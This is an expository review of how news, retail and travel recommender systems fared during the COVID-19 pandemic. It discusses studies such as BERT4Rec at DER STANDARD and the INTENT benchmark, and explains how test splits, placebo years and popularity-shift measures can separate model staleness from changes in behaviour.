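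Crowding also gives the model more examples of each article to learn from, and research on ordinary data suggests that this affects accuracy. *Explaining the Performance of Collaborative Filtering Methods With Optimal Data Characteristics* (2023) found that the amount of information per user and per item accounted for much of the variation in the accuracy of seven methods. In online shopping, *Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Approaches for Session-based Recommendation in E-Commerce* (2020) reports that accuracy depends on how often the average item appears, how long sessions are and how many there are. At DER STANDARD in March 2020, shorter sessions gave the model less information about each reader, but it had two-thirds more clicks per article.

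The same algorithm can score very differently on different datasets. *From Variability to Stability* (2024) ran 11 algorithms on 30 public datasets, and the most consistent, a linear model called EASE, averaged an NDCG@10 of 0.014 on one group of datasets and 0.124 on another. Denser datasets with more popularity bias tended to be easier to predict, though the paper is unclear on this, since it also lists pronounced popularity bias among the things that make prediction harder.

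The number of different articles opened is weaker evidence of crowding than it looks. DER STANDARD published around 142,000 articles in the study's thirty months, about 1,100 a week, yet readers opened some 50,000 different articles in a single week. Most of those must have come from the archive. The drop to 41,607 in the first wave may therefore mean mainly that fewer people read old articles. In the second wave the number did not drop, and accuracy was still higher than before the pandemic.

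Clicks per article rose in all three waves, but this average would have risen just as much if every article had gained readers in proportion. The top ten depends instead on the leading articles' share of traffic. Kolb and colleagues don't report that share or the score of a most-read list, either of which would have shown how much of the gain came from readers crowding onto the leading articles.

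Clicks per article were highest in the first wave and then declined, while accuracy rose slightly. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be noise. They could also reflect session length, which recovered from 6.5 clicks to 7.3 over the same period. However, sessions were longest in November 2019, when accuracy was lowest.

### Why this does not contradict the reports of failure

None of the models in the study was out of date when it was tested. The one that Kolb and colleagues tested on late March 2020 was trained on clicks from that same week, so its score measures how predictable readers were once the training data included the change. Similarly, in the invented shop that sells 30,000 masks and 300 phone cases, a retrained model does very well even though the old one is nearly always wrong.

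The study's click counts allow a rough estimate of how accurate an old model would have been. Like a pure collaborative filter, BERT4Rec has no useful vector for an article that nobody had clicked before training ended. In the first-wave week, 91% of clicks went to COVID articles. In November 2019, only 127 of 13.7 million clicks went to such articles, perhaps old pieces about other coronaviruses. If the readers in the test set clicked in the same proportions as everyone else, a model trained in November could have predicted at most about 9% of their March clicks correctly, while the new model predicted 37%.

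Most of that gap would have opened up even without a pandemic, because nearly all of the news in March is new every year. A newspaper that relies on this kind of model has to retrain it constantly anyway, so it would be more useful for its engineers to know how well a model that is a few hours or a day old copes when a big story breaks. A test that uses training clicks from the same week it tests on cannot measure this.

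### Narrower lists

The better scores came with a loss of variety, at least at first. Kolb and colleagues compared the keywords of every pair of articles among the ten recommended for each test session. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of keywords two articles share divided by the number of different keywords they have between them. The average similarity rose about fourteenfold in the first wave, from 0.006 to 0.080, then fell to 0.017 and 0.014.

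On this scale, which runs to 1, even articles that share a keyword can score low. If every article had five keywords, two articles with one in common would score only 1/9, or 0.11. On that assumption, a list would average 0.080 if 72% of its pairs shared one keyword and the rest shared none. The same calculation gives 5% before the pandemic, and 15% and 12% in the later waves.

Between the first and second waves, the variety of topics people read about mostly returned. Topic similarity dropped by almost four-fifths, while accuracy, measured by Hit@10, rose slightly. This suggests that the model predicts better when many people read the same articles, whether or not those articles share a topic.

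The narrower lists do not seem enough to show a "filter bubble", in which a recommender keeps giving readers more of what they already read, although Kolb and colleagues interpret them that way. They produced the lists offline, so no reader saw them, and the model was reproducing the pattern of a week in which nine clicks in ten went to one subject. A live system that showed such lists might well have narrowed people's reading further, because a recommender's output becomes part of its next training data, but the study did not measure this.

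The narrowing still matters to anyone who judges a recommender by its accuracy. In March 2020, the site's engineers would have seen Hit@10 rise by ten points and might have concluded that the system was serving readers better than ever. An editor who thought people needed an occasional break from the virus might have disagreed, but she could not have used the accuracy score to support her view. Accuracy may also have fallen for some readers even as the average rose. Recommenders generally do worst for people with little interest in popular items, and Kolb and colleagues don't report a separate score for readers who avoided COVID news.

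### Limits of four single weeks

The study covers one newspaper and one model with default settings. Kolb and colleagues say they chose single weeks because BERT4Rec takes so much computing power to train, and that they plan to compare other kinds of model later. These limits are normal for a workshop paper. A more serious limit is that the study includes only one week from before the pandemic, so it isn't clear how much the score varies in normal times. Scores for ten or so other weeks of 2019 would show whether 0.277 was typical or that November week was unusually hard to predict.

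Comparing November 2019 with November 2020 rules out the season as an explanation. But the second-wave week began five days after a terrorist attack in Vienna and fell just after the American presidential election, and 56% of clicks that week were on articles unrelated to COVID. Big stories of any kind draw readers to the same articles, so part of that week's gain may be due to news other than COVID.

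The filters also kept 8.7 million clicks in November 2019, or 64% of that week's total, but 12.1 million in March 2020, or only 22%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a likely cause is that many of the new visitors read too few articles to pass the filters. If so, the first-wave scores reveal little about how well the model served people who arrived because of the pandemic. Those readers are presumably the hardest to recommend articles to, because the recommender has so few clicks from them.

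### A live trial during a lockdown announcement

Crowding does not help every recommender. *What Drives Readership?* (Lacic, Fadljevic and colleagues, 2021) describes a live trial on DiePresse, another Austrian news site, from 27 October to 9 November 2020. The trial has no pre-pandemic data, but it includes 31 October, when the government announced a new lockdown, and 2 November, the day of the Vienna attack. A conference poster by Lacic and colleagues reports 2.67 million reads of 17,372 articles.

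The skewness and kurtosis of the number of reads per article measure concentration directly, since both rise when a few articles draw far more readers than the rest. Both peaked around the two events among subscribers as well as anonymous visitors, even though subscribers otherwise read more widely. These measures are better evidence of crowding than DER STANDARD's average clicks per article because they respond to how unequal the counts are.

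The recommender matched readers to articles by topic. It gave each article 25 topic weights, averaged the weights of the articles each reader had read, and suggested the six articles closest to that average, normally from the past 48 hours. When the lockdown was announced, people on phones and tablets became more likely to scroll far enough to see the suggestions, but the click-through rate (the share of seen suggestions that people clicked) fell. Lacic and colleagues plot the drop without stating its size. They attribute it mostly to anonymous visitors, who wanted the popular articles about the announcement but got articles that matched their session's topics.

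If this explanation is right, fresher data would not have fixed this recommender. Most of its articles were already at most two days old, and it built an anonymous visitor's profile entirely from her current session. But it had no count of what everybody else was reading, which BERT4Rec picks up from the clicks it trains on. Readers crowding onto the same articles could therefore raise BERT4Rec's accuracy while lowering this recommender's.

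The trial could have tested this explanation, because one of its five approaches was a plain list of the most popular articles. If the other four were failing to account for popularity, that list should have kept performing well on 31 October. But Lacic and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the five over the full two weeks, so they pooled the results and gave no daily figures for each approach. The attack on 2 November also complicates the explanation, because reading became concentrated again but the click-through rate hardly changed. Instead, the share of suggestions that people saw fell.

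### Music, retail and travel

Outside news, studies whose logs span March 2020 mostly describe behaviour and don't measure how well a recommender predicted it. *Sudden Attention Shifts on Wikipedia During the COVID-19 Crisis* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and colleagues, 2020) found a brief rise in page views across 12 language editions and a longer-lasting change in the topics people looked up. *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19* (Berke, Calacci and colleagues, 2025) found that thousands of American customers bought more from Amazon in the first year of the pandemic, but that by 2022 their purchases were no higher than expected from the earlier trend.

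Music listening may have become harder to predict during the pandemic, unlike news reading. Kim, Askin and Evans (2023), in *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration*, followed 44,794 users of the streaming service Deezer and found that their listening moved further from their own previous six months during lockdowns, and again when countries reopened, without converging on the global average. Listeners who leave their old habits without turning to the same hits should be harder to predict, even with a newly trained model. The gain at DER STANDARD may therefore be particular to a field where a crisis gives everyone the same thing to read about. This is a guess, because Kim and colleagues did not test a recommender.

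*Understanding the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Transportation-related Behaviors* (2022) found that the usual peak in Baidu Maps check-ins in mainland China moved from weekends to Wednesdays and Thursdays in early 2020.

Yet travel is also the hardest field in which to compare a recommender's accuracy before and during the pandemic, because the data is missing. *Point of Interest Recommendation* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate systems that suggest places to visit, reports no known public dataset collected and released since the pandemic. Some researchers left the period out on purpose. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) used Tripadvisor reviews only up to 31 January 2020 for a prototype hotel-booking site, because the pandemic was likely to change who travelled and what they cared about in a hotel.

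## How test splits are built to imitate a shock

Neither the company reports nor the reader logs measure how well a model trained before March 2020 would have ranked what people chose afterwards. Anyone with a dated log can measure this offline by training a model on one part of the log and testing it on another. The result depends heavily on the split, which is the rule that assigns interactions to each part. The most common splits include some interactions from the shock in the training data, and the splits that researchers design to test robustness usually imitate only one aspect of a shock.

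### How a model comes to learn from the future

Eight purchases from the invented shop are enough to show the problem. Suppose the shock arrives on 11 March.

| Customer | Purchases |
|---|---|
| A | phone case (10 January), charger (20 February) |
| B | phone case (5 February), masks (16 March), hand sanitiser (23 March) |
| C | charger (12 February), masks (18 March), masks (2 April) |

A random split withholds a random share of the log for testing and trains on the rest. If it withholds two of these eight purchases, at least one of the three mask purchases stays in the training data. On a real log with thousands of mask purchases, masks would make up about the same share of both sets, so the model would face almost no shift.

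A leave-one-out split withholds each customer's last purchase: A's charger, B's sanitiser and C's second lot of masks. Of the five purchases left for training, two are masks and two are phone cases. The model therefore predicts A's purchase of 20 February after learning from sales made almost a month later. Sun (2023) works through a similar case with three users in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* and points out that no live recommender could have had this information.

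A global time split applies one calendar cutoff to all customers. With the cutoff at 11 March, the model trains on the four purchases from January and February and predicts the four from March and April. Its training data contains no mask purchases, so the model is fully stale. Customer A drops out of the test because she bought nothing after the cutoff.

The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) sorts splits into random, time-aware and benchmark-specific types. A time-aware split can still leak future data into training. Leave-one-out, for example, keeps each user's events in order without applying the same cutoff date to all users.

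Most studies of sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones, still use leave-one-out splits. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) examined 75 papers on such systems from three conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found that 77.3% held out each user's last events, while 16% used a global time split. Sun had earlier counted 88 papers on recommenders of all kinds from the ACM Recommender Systems conference between 2020 and 2022. Of these, 34% split the data at random, 25% held out last events and about 19% used a single cutoff.

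Leave-one-out has the advantage of testing every user, whereas a global cutoff tests only those who return after the cutoff date. But leave-one-out test events can come from almost any date. In the eight datasets that Gusak and colleagues examined, the test events were spread over at least two-thirds of the period the log covered. On a log running from 2018 to 2022, a leave-one-out score would combine results for users who left before the pandemic with results for users still active two years into it, and the model would have trained on data from before and during the pandemic.

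Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, measured how much easier leave-one-out splitting makes the task by calculating the share of item-to-item steps in the test data (a user viewing item j straight after item i) that also occurred in the training data. On two shopping logs, this share was higher under leave-one-out than under a time-based split of the same size. On a third log, which covered only 18 days, the shares were similar, presumably because behaviour had little time to change.

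The leak does less harm to comparisons between models. Gusak and colleagues trained more than 300 configurations of three models and compared their ranking under leave-one-out with their ranking under the most realistic global time split. The average rank correlation (Kendall's) was 0.71, which means that any two configurations were ranked in the same order under both splits roughly six times out of seven. That might be good enough for choosing between two models for ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show how much accuracy either would lose in a shock. None of these comparisons used a log that contained a known shock.

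### Choices that can pass for shock damage

A global time split leaves several decisions open, including which event after the cutoff to test. Some of these choices lower the score even without a shock. In Zvuk, a log of music listening, the median gap between plays was 14 seconds, but the first play after the cutoff came about four days after the previous one, because a cutoff tends to fall between sessions. Gusak and colleagues found that models scored lower on this first item than on later ones. They advise against testing on it but consider the last item or a random one acceptable. After a shock, however, the last item reflects the later part of the test period, when people may have settled into new habits. Testing every event in turn and reporting the score week by week would also show the early drop in accuracy.

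Researchers must also decide which events the model receives as input when it makes a prediction. Gusak and colleagues include everything the user did before the test item, even after the cutoff, as many live systems do. To predict customer C's purchase of 2 April, a sequential model trained before the shock would then receive her mask purchase of 18 March as input, while matrix factorisation with a fixed vector for each user would receive nothing new. The two models may therefore lose different amounts of accuracy simply because one has more recent inputs.

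Setting aside validation data to choose a model's settings can also leave the model out of date. Under a global time split, this data usually comes from the last weeks before the cutoff, so the model never trains on the most recent behaviour. On Amazon's beauty reviews, where the validation period was about two months, Gusak and colleagues put that data back into the training set after choosing the settings, which raised a transformer model's NDCG@10 from 0.022 to 0.040. Part of the gain came from having more data, but researchers who skipped this step when studying March 2020 would start with a model already two months out of date and could mistake the lost accuracy for an effect of the pandemic.

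### Test sets with a shift built in

Many researchers build a shift into the test set instead of waiting for a shock. In *Dual Test-time Training for Out-of-distribution Recommender System*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define the out-of-distribution problem as one where the training and test data are disjoint and come from different distributions. This definition covers gradual and seasonal changes as well as shocks. Their examples are a boy who moves on from comic books to sport as he grows up and a restaurant that changes its dishes with the seasons.

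Researchers build a **popularity-balanced** test set by drawing interactions with a probability that falls as the item's popularity rises, so that every item appears about equally often. They leave the training data unbalanced. As in a real shock, the old popularity ranking stops being a good guide, but the test set has no new ranking to replace it. In April 2020, Amazon shoppers concentrated on masks, disinfectant and paper goods. Ignoring popularity altogether therefore helps a model on a balanced test set but hurts it after a real shock, which matters when judging training methods that try to remove popularity from the vectors. Balanced test sets also usually come from the same weeks as the training data, with the same goods in stock.

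In a **weekday/weekend split**, the model trains on Monday to Friday and is tested on Saturday and Sunday. The same people choose from nearly the same items in a different situation, and the change is abrupt, as it is in a shock. But the change reverses within two days and has happened every week since the log began. Unless the researcher adds a calendar cutoff, the model also trains on weekdays that come after the weekends it is tested on. A pandemic can disrupt the weekly pattern itself, as it did when the peak in Baidu Maps check-ins moved from the weekend to midweek.

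Training on one city and testing on another changes both what suppliers offer and what sells, whereas the weekday split hardly changes what suppliers offer. This resembles a lockdown in that some familiar places or products are no longer available. But if few users appear in both cities, the test mostly measures how well a model handles users it has no data on. Unlike a lockdown, the split also doesn't require anyone to change their habits, so the second city's residents may be entirely predictable to a model trained on their own past behavior.

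Some test splits hold out the latest 20% of each user's events. *CVTT* (Andronov and Kolesnikov, 2022) calls this a temporal user split and warns that it can leak. The split captures changes in each user's choices over time, but it has no single calendar cutoff. Suppose one user joined in January 2019 and left that June, while another was active throughout 2020. The first user's test events might come from June 2019, and the second's from November and December 2020, with the second user's events from March to October going into training. The model then learns from pandemic behavior before it predicts choices made a year earlier. Papers that report accuracy under "temporal shift" can mean this split or a global one, which uses the same cutoff date for all users, so the term alone does not show whether the model was trained only on data from before the test period.

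**Mixtures.** *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* reports tests under popularity shift, temporal shift, exposure shift and a mixture of popularity shift and noise. For exposure shift, it uses a synthetic version of a book-rating dataset in which every user has seen every book. Combining shifts is closer to a real shock, which changes several things at once, but the separate shifts in a mixture lack a common cause. The paper gives the example of pandemic lockdowns, which raised demand for medical, fitness and entertainment products together, so a model might wrongly predict that people who want exercise equipment also want medical supplies. Similarly, panic both raises demand for masks and empties the shelves of them. Adding noise to a popularity shift does not reproduce these links.

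All five constructions also largely leave out which choices were available to the user. Sun gives the example of two people who buy the same phone, one on the day of its release and one shortly before the maker discontinues it. Their purchases look identical in the log, but they turned down different alternatives. During a shortage the alternatives change within days, and a customer may buy an unfamiliar brand of flour only because the usual one is sold out.

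### A split placed at the pandemic itself

A shock-aligned split avoids much of this artificiality by dividing the data around a real event. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) applied such a split to SALT, a set of supply-chain records. Lee trained models on data from before February 2020, validated them on data from February to July, and tested them on records from after July. The eight tasks are classification, not recommendation, and include predicting an order's payment terms, its shipping condition and the sales office responsible.

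The study measures coverage rather than plain accuracy. Each model returns a set of possible labels, and coverage is how often that set contains the right one. The sets are adjusted on validation data so that coverage should be 90%. Coverage is a little like Hit@k with a k that varies from case to case.

Between validation and testing, coverage fell by 77.1 percentage points for payment terms and by just over 71 points for two other tasks. Four tasks lost between 8.5 and 18.5 points, and the sales office task lost 0.1. The same event therefore affected the models very differently, even though all of them used records from the same supply chain.

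Lee also ran a placebo split, training on 2018, validating on the first half of 2019 and testing on the second half. The largest drop was 2.0 points. This is good evidence that ordinary ageing does not explain the losses of 2020, though the placebo models had a shorter training period, as Lee acknowledges. In the pandemic split, the validation months used as the baseline already include the start of the pandemic. The measured drops therefore compare its early phase with its later one and leave out part of the loss that occurred when it first arrived.

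Retraining every quarter recovered 18.9 of the 71.6 points that the stale models had lost in predicting shipping conditions, but it hardly helped in predicting the sales group, another of the worst-hit tasks. These figures come from a single training run and may be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs. Over 50 runs, models predicting an item's shipping point lost 18.5 points on average, but the median loss was only 1.2 because a minority of them failed badly. A single run could therefore have shown either a severe loss or almost none.

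### A recipe for measuring the damage

The same approach works for a recommender, with some additions:

1. Choose the cutoff from an outside record, such as the date of a lockdown order. Picking the date at which accuracy falls would guarantee a drop. Because people may react before the official date, check the preceding weeks too.
2. Choose the model's settings on the last weeks before the cutoff, retrain it on everything up to the cutoff, and then leave it unchanged. The validation data should be in time order. When Andronov and Kolesnikov compared time-ordered with random splits for training and validation, the time-ordered version did better on later data in 18 of 24 cases.
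3. Repeat the whole procedure one year earlier, as a placebo. The length of each period, the filters and the number of candidate items should all stay the same.
4. Train a further model on data up to the start of each test week and score it on the same purchases as the stale one. Do this in the placebo year as well.
5. Measure how far popularity moved in each year.

The retrained model in step 4 needs enough data for the comparison to be fair. Hidasi and Czapp found that a neural network beat a simpler method based on similar sessions by 5.7% in recall@5 when both had the full training set, but did 29.6% worse when both had only the last 14 days of it. A network trained only on the first two weeks of a pandemic might therefore do worse than the older model because it had too few examples, even if the older model's data was misleading.

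The dates in the log also need checking. Hidasi and Czapp note that the date of a rating can differ from the date the person used the item. A customer might review in April something she bought in February, so splitting a log of reviews at a March cutoff would put her February purchase in the test set.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The "before" score comes from a model trained on data up to one week before the cutoff and tested on the week between then and the cutoff. Percentages in brackets are changes from that score.

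| Hit@10 | Shock year | Placebo year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stale model, after the cutoff | 0.20 (−50%) | 0.34 (−15%) |
| Retrained model, after the cutoff | 0.30 (−25%) | 0.38 (−5%) |

The stale model lost 50% of its accuracy at the shock and 15% at the placebo, so ordinary ageing does not explain 35 percentage points of the loss. Without the placebo, the pandemic would have seemed to cause the full 50% loss.

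In this example, using the old model accounts for only 15 of those 35 points. The retrained model also did worse than usual, losing 25% in the shock year compared with 5% in the placebo year, so the other 20 points would have remained even if the company had retrained every week. A control that needs no training, such as repeating the user's last item, can help to show whether those 20 points reflect less predictable behaviour or a retrained model that still had too few examples of the new habits.

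Subtracting one percentage from the other assumes that the losses from ageing and the shock are additive. If each instead removes a fraction of the remaining accuracy, the shock's fraction is 1 − 0.50/0.85, or 41%. Reporting the raw scores lets readers do either calculation.

### How far did popularity move?

For step 5, a convenient measure is total variation distance. It takes each item's share of purchases before (p) and after (q), adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

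TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If three products held shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the shock and hold 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after it, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. This means 30% of purchases would have to move to a different product to turn one set of shares into the other. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two periods have no products in common. It reflects the swap between the first and third products, which a histogram of the counts would not show. A popularity-balanced test set, which gives each product a third of purchases, would be only 0.17 away from the original shares.

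On a large catalogue, chance alone can produce a large distance. Suppose a shop has 10,000 equally popular items and sells 10,000 units in each of two weeks. Random variation in which items sell would give a distance of about 0.52, even though demand has not changed. With a hundred times as many sales, the distance would be about 0.06. The distance in the shock year is therefore hard to interpret without the distance in the placebo year, measured on a similar number of sales. Grouping rare items into categories also reduces the noise, but it hides shifts within a category.

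A large distance also does not always mean a large loss of accuracy. On SALT, Lee found that standard shift detectors detected a shift for all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to how much coverage each task lost. The paper *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* offers a possible reason. Under its simplifying assumptions, the upper limit on a model's error grows with the total variation distance multiplied by the weight the model gives to whatever has shifted, so even a large shift does little harm if that weight is small.

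### Seasons, departures and new goods

Placing the placebo exactly a year earlier removes most seasonal effects, but not those of holidays whose dates change from year to year. Easter fell on 12 April in 2020 and on 21 April in 2019, so a test covering the first two weeks of April would include it in 2020 but not in 2019. The earlier year must also have been free of major shocks, and the log must reach back far enough to train a comparable model.

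A single placebo doesn't show how much the drop varies between ordinary months. Andronov and Kolesnikov repeated a global time split at regular intervals on three public datasets, retraining each time, and found that accuracy changed over time on all of them. Some data updates sharply changed the scores of several methods but barely affected another's. If placebo drops for the invented shop ranged from 5% to 25% over ten dates, a drop of 50% would stand out, but one of 28% would not. Where lockdowns began on different dates, a region still open in the same week can serve as an additional control, as long as its residents were not already changing their habits in anticipation.

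A recommender's average score can change when customers leave, even if the model and the remaining customers' behaviour stay the same. Suppose half of a shop's customers have a Hit@10 of 0.50 and half have 0.30, for an average of 0.40. If everyone in the first group leaves, the average falls to 0.30, a drop of 25%. To avoid this, a study can compute the "before" score only from customers who also appear after the cutoff, and report new customers separately.

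Filters can remove the people a shock affected. Andronov and Kolesnikov kept only users and items with at least one interaction in every period, which reduced their Amazon film data from 889,000 users to 6,135 and their Yelp data from 1.9 million to 8,297. This filter makes sense for comparing models on a stable population, but in a study of a shock it would exclude everyone who left or joined because of the shock, along with every product that appeared or disappeared.

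New products raise a similar problem because a stale collaborative filter has no vectors for them. Dropping them from the test makes the filter look better than it would in use. If they stay in, the score combines the effects of missing vectors and old popularity counts. Reporting the score both with and without them separates the two effects, and the placebo year shows what share of the test data new products normally make up.

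Removing rare items, a common practice, can also let in information from the future. If a product sold three units before the shock and 3,000 after it, a rule that requires at least five sales will keep it when applied to the whole log but remove it when applied to the training data alone. At the cutoff, the company would have had only the training data.

### Logs shaped by the old recommender

Even a careful split tests models against choices that people made while using another recommender. If that live system was out of date and kept recommending phone cases, the resulting clicks count as correct predictions for any stale model that ranks cases first, so the offline test understates how much accuracy the stale model has lost. If the company retrained its live system every day, the log will contain more clicks on items that a freshly trained model ranks highly, and the test may overstate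 the gap between the stale and retrained models.

Researchers can check for this with a record of impressions, the items the system showed each user. Sun names three public datasets that include impressions, one of which is MIND, a Microsoft news dataset covering six weeks. A researcher can then score the choices people made from the recommended list separately from those they reached another way, such as through the search box. If the stale model falls much further behind on the searches, the live recommender was probably inflating the stale model's score, though people who search may also differ from those who browse.

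## How much accuracy models lose when tested on a later period

In *INTENT*, Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy recommenders lose when the test period moves past the end of their training data. SASRec, a widely used sequence model, lost between 25% and 68%, depending on the dataset. INTENT is a benchmark with fixed data, splits and scoring rules that any group can rerun. Kvist and colleagues designed it for banks, which train models on customers' transactions but evaluate them on private records. They found no public bank data that met their requirements, so they used logs of shopping, product reviews and video watching. The test period falls in 2020 for two of the five logs.

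### Seven test cells

In every test case, a model predicts a user's next item from her earlier ones. INTENT sorts the cases by user, period and item. A user is known if her events were in the training data, and new if she is among the random 10% of users whom Kvist and colleagues left out of it. The period is before or after a cutoff date, and an item is seen if it appears in the training data and new if it doesn't. This gives seven groups instead of eight, because a known user's events before the cutoff are part of the training data and so cannot contain new items.

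| User | Period | Item | H&M users | REES46 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Past | Seen | 788,000 | 8.0 million |
| Known | Future | Seen | 360,000 | 3.1 million |
| Known | Future | New | 227,000 | 554,000 |
| New | Past | Seen | 88,000 | 890,000 |
| New | Past | New | 471 | 1,682 |
| New | Future | Seen | 40,000 | 339,000 |
| New | Future | New | 25,000 | 61,000 |

H&M is the clothing chain, and REES46 is the log of an online store that sells many kinds of goods. "New" means new to the model, so a new user may have shopped at H&M for years. An item can also count as new before the cutoff if only held-out users bought it. This is rare. Only 471 H&M customers bought such items, fewer than the benchmark's minimum of 1,000 users per cell, so Kvist and colleagues do not rank models on them.

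### How the benchmark picks its dates

No single cutoff date would work for all five logs, because H&M and REES46 end in 2020 and another log begins in 2022. Kvist and colleagues therefore apply the same rule to each log. They aim to put 80% of all events in the training data and accept 75% to 85%. Because the training data leaves out a tenth of users, about 89% of all events must fall before the cutoff to reach that target. They consider the start of each month as a possible cutoff, or each day if the log covers 62 days or fewer, and use the midpoint of the dates that qualify.

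Kvist and colleagues fixed this rule before testing any model, so they could not have chosen a date that made the losses look large. But the rule does not depend on world events, so it produces a shock-aligned split only by accident.

Few public logs are suitable for this kind of test. Kvist and colleagues examined 59 families of datasets and found that 19 had no calendar times for putting events in order. One was Instacart's public grocery basket dataset, which numbers each customer's orders but does not date them. Researchers could not use it to study a lockdown even if it covered the right months.

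### Four reference models

Each model ranks the full catalogue, and its score is NDCG@10 averaged over users.

- **Repeat-last** puts the user's previous item first and ties all the others. It has no parameters to fit, so it serves as the training-free control.
- **Popularity** combines the user's own past items (weight 0.7) with how often everyone chose each item in the training data (weight 0.3). The personal part updates after every event, while the general part stays as it was at the cutoff.
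- **SASRec** is a transformer, a type of neural network, which predicts the next item from the user's last 50 events. It learns a vector for every item in the training data.
- **SASRec-F** builds an item's vector from the words in its title, category, brand and similar fields. For items in the training data it adds a learned identifier. It can therefore score an item that it has never met.

All four models take a user's latest events as input, even after the cutoff, and none stores a fixed vector for each user. This is why SASRec's scores for new and known users after the cutoff are within 4% of each other on every dataset.

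### What crossing the cutoff costs

SASRec is the best of the four on all five datasets at predicting which seen item a known user will choose after the cutoff. On H&M, its score of 0.034 is twice that of the popularity rule. Kvist and colleagues measure how much accuracy it loses over time by comparing its scores for new users before and after the cutoff. Using known users would exaggerate the loss, because the model had trained on their past events.

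The table gives the share of its earlier score that each model keeps on seen items.

| Dataset | Cutoff | Days tested | SASRec keeps | Repeat-last keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon home and kitchen reviews | September 2022 | 377 | 73% | 36% |
| H&M purchases | July 2020 | 83 | 59% | 71% |
| REES46 store | April 2020 | 29 | 32–75% | 79% |
| MicroLens videos | September 2022 | 11 | 32–75% | no figure |
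| KuaiRand videos | 6 May 2022 | 2 | 32–75% | no significant change |

Kvist and colleagues report that repeat-last lost between 21% and 64% of its accuracy on Amazon, H&M and REES46. It lost 64% on Amazon and 29% on H&M, so it must have lost 21% on REES46, keeping 79%. For SASRec, they give separate figures only for Amazon and H&M, so only the overall range is known for the other three datasets.

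These percentages can be compared within a row because both models were tested on the same events. Comparing them between rows is harder because the test lasts two days on KuaiRand and 377 days on Amazon. A longer test does not always mean a larger loss, since SASRec lost less accuracy on Amazon than it did over 83 days on H&M.

### What repeating the last item can separate

Because repeat-last cannot become outdated, Kvist and colleagues interpret its losses as a change in behaviour and attribute only a model's additional loss to the model being outdated. On H&M, SASRec lost 41% and repeat-last lost 29%, a difference of 12 percentage points. If the two losses compound rather than add, the loss from SASRec being outdated is 1 − 0.59/0.71, or 17% of the score that remained after the change in behaviour. Either way, retraining SASRec every week might have recovered much less than 41%.

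The same subtraction gives an absurd result on Amazon, where SASRec lost 27% and the control lost 64%, so the model's own loss would be minus 37 points. The control therefore does not limit how well other models can do.

Repeat-last ranks the item a user has just chosen first and ties all the others. Tied items receive the average rank of their group, which in any large catalogue is far outside the top ten. Its NDCG@10 is therefore the share of events in which a user chooses the same item again, which on Amazon means reviewing the same product twice in a row. A decline in these repeats would be very weak evidence of whether someone who has reviewed a cake tin will review a whisk next, which is the kind of pattern SASRec learns.

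On REES46, immediate repeats are common because the log records viewing a product, putting it in the basket and paying for it as separate events. Kvist and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the scores. Because of these repeats, the control's loss of 21% could also come from people browsing more and buying less, even if their tastes were as predictable as before.

Kvist and colleagues conclude that behaviour after the cutoff was harder to predict "from history, whatever the model", which is a stronger claim than the control supports. Suppose customers of the invented shop stop buying phone cases twice in a row after a shock and start buying masks followed by hand sanitiser. Repeat-last would lose accuracy, but a freshly trained sequence model could easily learn the new pattern. INTENT does not include such a model for comparison.

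Part of the change may also come from a change in which users were tested. On REES46, 890,000 held-out users chose seen items before the cutoff and 339,000 did so after it. On Amazon, the number fell from 685,000 to 178,000. Some decline is expected because the later period is much shorter, but if the customers who repeat their choices most left, the control would lose accuracy even if nobody's habits changed.

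KuaiRand does not have this problem, since 2,722 held-out users appear before the cutoff and 2,646 after it. On this dataset, the popularity rule kept only 8% of its score over two days, while repeat-last did not change significantly. Kvist and colleagues suggest that the videos popular in training were not the ones people watched afterwards. This is the clearest case in the benchmark of a model failing while the habit that the control measures stayed the same.

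### New items

SASRec has no vector for an item that was absent from training, so its accuracy on such items is zero. The losses of 25% to 68% exclude these items, so they understate the loss a business would have seen. If 30% of a shop's later purchases were of new products, a model that kept 59% of its accuracy on the other purchases would keep 0.7 × 59%, or 41%, overall.

For known users choosing new items, repeat-last is the best of the four models on every dataset except MicroLens. It succeeds when a user returns to a product they first chose after the cutoff. In the invented shop's log, customer C bought masks on 18 March and again on 2 April. Repeat-last misses the first purchase but predicts the second, although masks are missing from the training data. Its accuracy on new items still fell by 20% to 57% on Amazon, H&M and REES46. A shop could add such a rule to a stale model with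 almost no effort, but the rule would never recommend a product the customer hadn't already chosen.

SASRec-F was meant to do better by using product descriptions. On MicroLens, which has the richest descriptions, its score on new items was 112% of its score on seen ones. The figure was 10% on H&M and 4% on REES46, and on Amazon the model scored close to zero despite having product titles. It also did 7% to 66% worse than SASRec on seen items after the cutoff. Product descriptions therefore did not generally make up for the lack of purchase records, at least in a model this simple.

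Kvist and colleagues did not tune any of the models and describe the scores as a lower reference. They trained SASRec for 20,000 steps, or about 5 million sequences, on every dataset. That is less than one sequence per known user on REES46 but more than 200 per known user on KuaiRand. A better-trained model might keep a different share of its accuracy. Two of the six authors work at Unbox AI, a company that develops models meant to handle new items without retraining, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary models cannot. However, there is little reason to doubt that a model scores zero on an item it has no vector for.

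### Two test periods inside the pandemic

The REES46 test covers April 2020 and the H&M test covers July to September 2020. Both periods fall within the pandemic, but Kvist and colleagues never mention it.

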